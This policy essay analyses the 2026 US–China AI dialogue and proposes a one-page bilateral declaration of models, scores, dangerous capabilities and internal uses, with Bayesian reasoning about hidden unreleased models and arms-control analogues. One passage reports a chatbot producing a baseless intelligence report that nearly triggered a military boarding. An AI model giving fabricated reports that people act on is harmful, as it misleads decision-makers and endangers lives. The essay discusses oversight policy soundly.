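The new dialogue began in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, and that chip export controls were not on the agenda.

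Within a week China had accepted the idea, at least in principle. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts that the White House and China's State Council published after Xi's state visit. Both texts establish a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The White House set the next exchange for "by November 2026" and the State Council for "in November 2026". The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese text calls it AI. Yet *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name. The two governments will probably need some time to define an unreleased model, since their texts don't even use the same name for the technology.

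The White House did not define an incident either, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) calls this the main open question, because whoever decides what counts as a serious threat also decides when the other side must be told. As of 17 November, officials had still not explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

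Bessent came closest to discussing test results on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) also describes this plan. Comparing methods would be useful, but it would not require either government to report a score.

The promised November round may have been Trump and Xi's conversation about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, since neither government seems to have published a record of any other session. In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), Xi asked for closer coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. The account doesn't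 mention testing. Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account mentions human control but not military decisions. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

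None of these statements mentions an exchange of scores. American officials have also limited how far the talks can go. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A declaration between two states would not create a global regulator, but its opponents in Washington could easily present it as a first step towards one.

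### A one-page draft

The draft below is an illustration, and neither government has proposed it. It is shorter than the yearly disclosure Scher and colleagues describe and leaves out the location of data centres.

| Field | What each government would enter |
|---|---|
| Best released model | Name, developer, release date, and whether the weights are public |
| Best unreleased model | Whether any company or agency has used a stronger model internally for more than 30 days and, if so, whether it is slightly, clearly or much stronger |
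| Scores | Results for both models on a set of tests that the two governments have agreed |
| Dangerous capabilities | Whether either model passes an agreed threshold for cyberattacks or for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons |
| Testing conditions | Who ran the tests, the prompts, agent software and computing budget, and whether safeguards were on |
| Internal uses | Whether the models help to develop their successors, and what part they play in military and intelligence decisions |
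| Responsible official | An office that answers for the entries, with a deputy and a telephone number that someone answers at any hour |

### The released model, its scores and the testing conditions

Anyone can already fill in the first field. On 3 December, Raschka's comparison had Claude Fable 5.2 as the best American model and Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best Chinese one. Developers want customers to know about their models, so the public information is very good. An official entry would add only the government's own view of which model is best, and giving that view could be awkward. At the end of 2025, models from Alibaba and Moonshot were within 0.2 points of each other on Epoch's index, so a declaration then would have required Beijing to tell a foreign power which company it thought was ahead. Allowing each government to list up to three models would avoid the problem with almost no drawback.

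Public scores are plentiful, but they rank models better than they measure the distance between them. An agreed set of tests would give both governments the same estimate to argue about and follow from one declaration to the next. It would not show which of the conflicting estimates of Kimi K3's lag was right, since another mixture of tests would give another answer.

The set would need to be large. Suppose it has 500 tasks and each country's best model solves about half of them. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference between the scores is

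√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

The governments could then be confident that one model was better only if it led by more than about six points. With 2,000 tasks, a lead of just over three points would be enough. The lead needed would usually be smaller because both models attempt the same tasks, but a lead of one or two points would still be very weak evidence that either was better.

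Someone would also have to keep the tasks secret. If the two governments exchanged their private tasks, developers in each country could train on the other's. An outside body that both governments trusted could hold the tasks and run the tests, but it would be hard to find one. Britain has the expertise, but its AI Security Institute already tests Chinese models together with CAISI.

Tests also become too easy. A declaration based on the school mathematics contest where GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied would have shown the two models as equal. Artificial Analysis can replace a test on its own, while two governments would have to negotiate each change. They could let technical experts replace tests without reopening the whole agreement, as Scher and colleagues suggest for definitions in their draft treaty. To keep declarations comparable over time, the experts would need to run both the old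 and new tests for at least one declaration.

Information about testing conditions is often good but inconsistent. Moonshot discloses a lot in its footnotes, and CAISI publishes its token budgets and statistical methods. But testers choose different conditions, which is probably why DeepSeek and CAISI got different scores for V4 Pro on the same software test. A declaration would add a common set of conditions, which would improve the comparison more than an official signature on the existing scores would.

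Much of this benefit doesn't require a declaration. If the two sides exchange testing practices, as Bessent expects, they could agree on conditions and let companies and independent testers run the tests. The testers would still need full access to the models, which Chinese testers don't have for closed American ones. Beijing would therefore learn more from a declared score for Fable 5.2 with its safeguards off, which it can't measure itself, than Washington would from a declared score for K3.1 Pro, since CAISI could find out most of that on its own.

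### The best unreleased model

The public record is weakest on unreleased models, especially Chinese ones, so a declaration that covered them would add the most, provided the other government believed it.

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China has a hidden model much stronger than any it has released. Suppose it also thinks that China would deny having such a model 70 percent of the time if it had one, and would otherwise admit it. If China had no such model, it would truthfully say so. Out of 100 possible cases, China would have a hidden model in 30 and deny it in 21 of those. It would also issue a denial in the 70 cases where it had no hidden model, for a total of 91 denials. Since 21 of those 91 would be false, a denial would lower Washington's estimate from 30 percent to about 23 percent.

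If Washington can check, it learns more. With *p* as the initial belief, *d* as the chance that a state with a hidden model denies it, and *c* as the chance that checks expose a false denial, the belief after an unexposed denial is

*p* × *d* × (1 − *c*) / (*p* × *d* × (1 − *c*) + 1 − *p*)

If checks expose half of the false denials, the result is 0.105 / 0.805, or 13 percent. Lowering the belief to 5 percent would require checks to expose about 82 percent of false denials, which is difficult because a company can copy software to another building.

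A leaderboard hardly changes the 30 percent estimate that the other country has a much better hidden model, because that country might release much the same public models whether or not it had one. Even if the public record were only 90 percent as likely with a hidden model as without one, the estimate would fall only to 28 percent.

All of these inputs are invented, and some strongly affect the result. If Washington thought that China would always deny having a hidden model, a denial without checks would leave Washington's estimate of the chance that one exists at 30 percent. Checks might also produce false accusations. If they did so in 10 percent of the cases where there was no hidden model, 100 cases would produce 7 false accusations and 10.5 true ones, so 40 percent of accusations would be wrong. A government that acted on every accusation could cause the crisis that the declaration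 was meant to prevent.

The calculation also shows why a declaration might not calm anyone. In nine of the 100 cases, China admits to a hidden model, and Washington's belief that one exists rises to 100 percent. Averaged over all possible answers, the belief is still 30 percent. If Washington's fears are correct, an honest declaration will confirm them. That confirmation may be useful, because a government can plan better for a model it knows about, but critics of public rankings would expect the news to speed up the race.

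In the American case, Beijing's starting estimate is much higher than 30 percent, because American newspapers have already reported that US companies have stronger models. If Beijing starts at 90 percent and makes the same assumptions, an American denial lowers its estimate only to 86 percent. Washington would do better to admit that such models exist and say roughly how strong they are.

The US government might not know what American companies' models can do, since the companies give it early access only voluntarily, and Beijing may know no more about its own companies' models. Each government would have to ask the companies and pass on their answers, so a false declaration could be an honest mistake. To address this, each government could list which companies it asked and what it asked them. The other side could then see gaps in the inquiry without having to prove that anyone lied.

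The timing of declarations is just as important. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 105 days before the company released a model with roughly the same general ability. A fixed yearly reporting date would have only a 29 percent chance of falling within a period of that length, but at least one quarterly date would always fall within it. Better still, each government could send a notice as soon as a model had been in internal use for 30 days. For Mythos Preview, that would have been 26 March 2026, 12 days before Anthropic announced the model.

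An entry about an unreleased model could also attract thieves. Foreign spies already know that Anthropic and OpenAI are worth stealing from, but a Chinese declaration might reveal that an obscure laboratory was ahead. Under the draft, a country would therefore declare only the model's rough level of ability, and not its name, owner or location. This reveals less but is harder to check, because inspectors wouldn't know where to look. The governments would have to decide how much secrecy to give up to have more confidence in each other's declarations, and the country that feared theft more would probably want the vaguer version.

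### Dangerous capabilities

Other governments already know a fair amount about how well released models can carry out cyberattacks, from the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 and from what some developers publish. Much less information is public about biological risks, and testers often measure whether a model refuses dangerous questions instead of how much its answers would help.

A declaration could report whether a model passed a threshold, without giving its score. If the threshold were completing the joint test's simulated network attack more than half the time, the United States would have answered yes in July and China, judging by K3, would have answered no. Both governments could understand such an answer without knowing what an index point means, and could use it to decide which models need stronger security.

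The two governments would find it hard to agree on the thresholds. The US government already keeps its own cyber thresholds classified, and good tests of AI's ability to help make biological weapons are dangerous to share. They might have to start with public tests that neither government considers very sensitive, and accept that these measure the most serious abilities badly.

A government could also exaggerate, claiming a cyber capability it didn't have in order to deter an attack. Such a claim is easier to check than a denial, because the government can demonstrate the ability on an agreed target in front of observers. It can't prove in the same way that a model doesn't exist. So a declaration would be most reliable about the abilities a state is willing to demonstrate, which are not necessarily the ones its rival worries about.

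### Internal uses and the responsible official

Capability scores don't show what a government or company does with a model. Anthropic has published its staff's estimates of how much Mythos Preview helped them, but most companies disclose much less, and armies disclose almost nothing. A rival could learn from a declaration whether models were helping to build their successors, which would give it some warning that progress might speed up. But this would soon be true of every leading company, so the declaration would have to state how much of the work models do without a person checking it, which is difficult to measure even from inside a company.

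Military uses matter more in a crisis. Huxiu recounts a CNN report that in spring 2026 an American intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. The US military had launched aircraft and assembled special forces to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they were unaware of the matter. Neither government has linked the incident to the new channel, though CNN published its story two days before Bessent proposed the alert system.

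The incident is a hard test for the understanding that Bessent announced in November. A person asked the chatbot the question, and officers acted on its answer, so if the boarding had gone ahead, the United States could still have said that humans made the decision. A useful entry would have to be more specific, such as a rule that no one may order a boarding or a strike based on an AI-generated report until an analyst has checked its sources. Neither army is likely to describe its procedures in such detail. Even if one did, its rival could not easily find out whether officers followed them under pressure.

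The last field, a named contact office, is the easiest to complete because it reveals no capability and needs no inspection. Bessent has led the talks for the United States, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng has led the trade talks for China, but Huxiu reports that China had not clearly assigned anyone to the incident channel by late September. The field should name an office with a deputy, not just a person, given how quickly CAISI has changed leaders. The office also has to answer the telephone, which the Chinese military did not do during the 2023 balloon crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. A quarterly declaration would give the two offices a routine reason to call each other before an emergency.

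### Two older systems of official returns

Official and independent records of the arms trade have existed side by side for more than 30 years. Since the early 1990s, the UN has asked governments to report their yearly imports and exports in seven categories, including tanks, combat aircraft, warships and missiles, to its Register of Conventional Arms. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) keeps its own database of major arms transfers since 1950, compiled from open sources such as newspapers, trade journals and official documents.

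SIPRI's database is more complete than the Register. More than 170 governments have reported to the Register at least once, but participation peaked at 126 in the early 2000s, and in many later years only about 40 to 60 took part. SIPRI doesn't need a government's permission to record a sale, so its coverage doesn't collapse when governments lose interest in reporting.

The Register still adds figures that governments have officially reported, and SIPRI uses them as one of its sources. When both the buyer and the seller report a deal, others can compare the two entries. They often differ, sometimes because one government counts a weapon when it leaves the factory and the other when it arrives. Governments are also invited to report the weapons they already hold and those they buy at home, which a database of international transfers doesn't cover. These entries are the closest equivalent to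 declaring an unreleased AI model, and most governments leave them out.

China's record on the Register shows how a political dispute could halt an exchange with the United States. China stopped reporting in 1998 because American returns listed arms sales to Taiwan, and it resumed only in 2007. The dispute was over Taiwan's status rather than the accuracy of the figures. The Register survived because dozens of other countries kept reporting, but a declaration system with only two members would end if either left, leaving only the public record.

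The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Since 1987 its parties have instead exchanged yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. Fewer than half of the parties sent reports until the early 2020s, when about 100 of some 185 did. Many governments let only other governments read their reports.

Scientific papers and laboratory websites already reveal some of this information, and academics have used them to map the world's highest-security laboratories. The official returns add details that outsiders would struggle to collect, such as the funding and organisation of a country's defence research. They also cover past activities. In 1992 Russia used its return to admit that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme after joining the Convention, although Western governments considered the account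 incomplete.

But the Soviet returns of the preceding years had hidden what was probably the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 2001 the New York Times revealed that the American returns had also left out secret defence projects, including a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Washington considered the projects legal. In both cases the other parties learned about the omission from defectors, journalists or a change of government, and nothing in the returns had indicated it.

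China has submitted biological returns since 1989. American officials complain that none of them acknowledges an offensive programme they believe China once had, and China denies that the programme existed. The returns haven't settled the dispute, but they have given the United States an official statement to challenge each year. An AI declaration could probably do at least that much. It might not reduce tension, though, since a document that one side considers false can prolong a dispute for decades.

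### Whether companies would publish less

Official reporting could damage the public record that everyone now relies on. At present, a mistake in Moonshot's footnotes only embarrasses the company. If Beijing copied the mistaken figure into a declaration, it could cause a diplomatic incident, and Moonshot's lawyers might advise the company to publish shorter footnotes. A government could also classify a score because it had become part of a confidential exchange. This worry is plausible because the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing evaluations for a time.

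Neither of the older systems offers much evidence on this point. SIPRI's database has continued alongside the Register, but it draws on many kinds of sources, while AI leaderboards depend heavily on companies letting outsiders use their models. Developers have already become less open without a declaration, so if they disclosed even less after one took effect, it would be hard to tell whether the declaration was the cause.

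The governments could reduce the risk by agreeing that nothing already public becomes secret because it appears in a declaration. They could also take responsibility only for their own entries, leaving companies responsible for the scores they publish. The second rule would weaken the declaration, since a government could blame every error on a developer. A reasonable compromise would be to require a correction within about a month of finding an error, and to treat only a failure to correct it as a breach.

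### Confirming or correcting public figures

A more modest arrangement would start from figures already public. Every three months, each side would send the other a short list of published claims about the recipient's models, and the recipient would confirm, correct or decline to comment on each one. The claims might cover a model's score, the computing power used to train it, or the conditions of a test.

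A formal declaration would be quick and need much less negotiation than a common set of tests. It would also reveal little that thieves could use, because the other side already has the figures. Companies would have some reason to keep publishing, since official confirmation could help them persuade sceptical customers. Beijing could, for instance, confirm or correct Moonshot's figure for the hacking skills of the unreleased version of K3.1 Pro, which outsiders cannot test, although CAISI can test the released version.

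A government's confirmation is only as good as its own knowledge. If a Chinese ministry had been asked in January 2025 about DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours, it would probably have asked DeepSeek and repeated the answer. That would have made the government responsible for the figure but added no new evidence. To add evidence, the ministry would need to inspect the company's computing records, which is most of the work of preparing a declaration.

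If a government confirmed every correct figure and declined to comment only on wrong ones, its rival would quickly learn that a refusal to comment meant the figure was wrong. The government would have to decline to comment on some correct figures too, but the more often it did so, the less useful the arrangement would become. Limiting refusals to, say, two out of ten claims would keep the replies useful while protecting a few secrets.

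China would learn more from American confirmations than the United States would from Chinese ones, because CAISI can already test Chinese open-weight models itself. The United States might therefore ask for something in return.

A formal declaration would probably cover unreleased models, which the arrangement doesn't. Nobody has published a figure for a model that outsiders have never heard of, so there would be nothing to confirm, and Washington's 30 percent in the earlier example wouldn't change. The governments could add a question to every list asking whether the other country has a much stronger unreleased model. As with a full declaration, the answer could be dishonest and hard to check, but the governments could try this without first agreeing on a set of tests.
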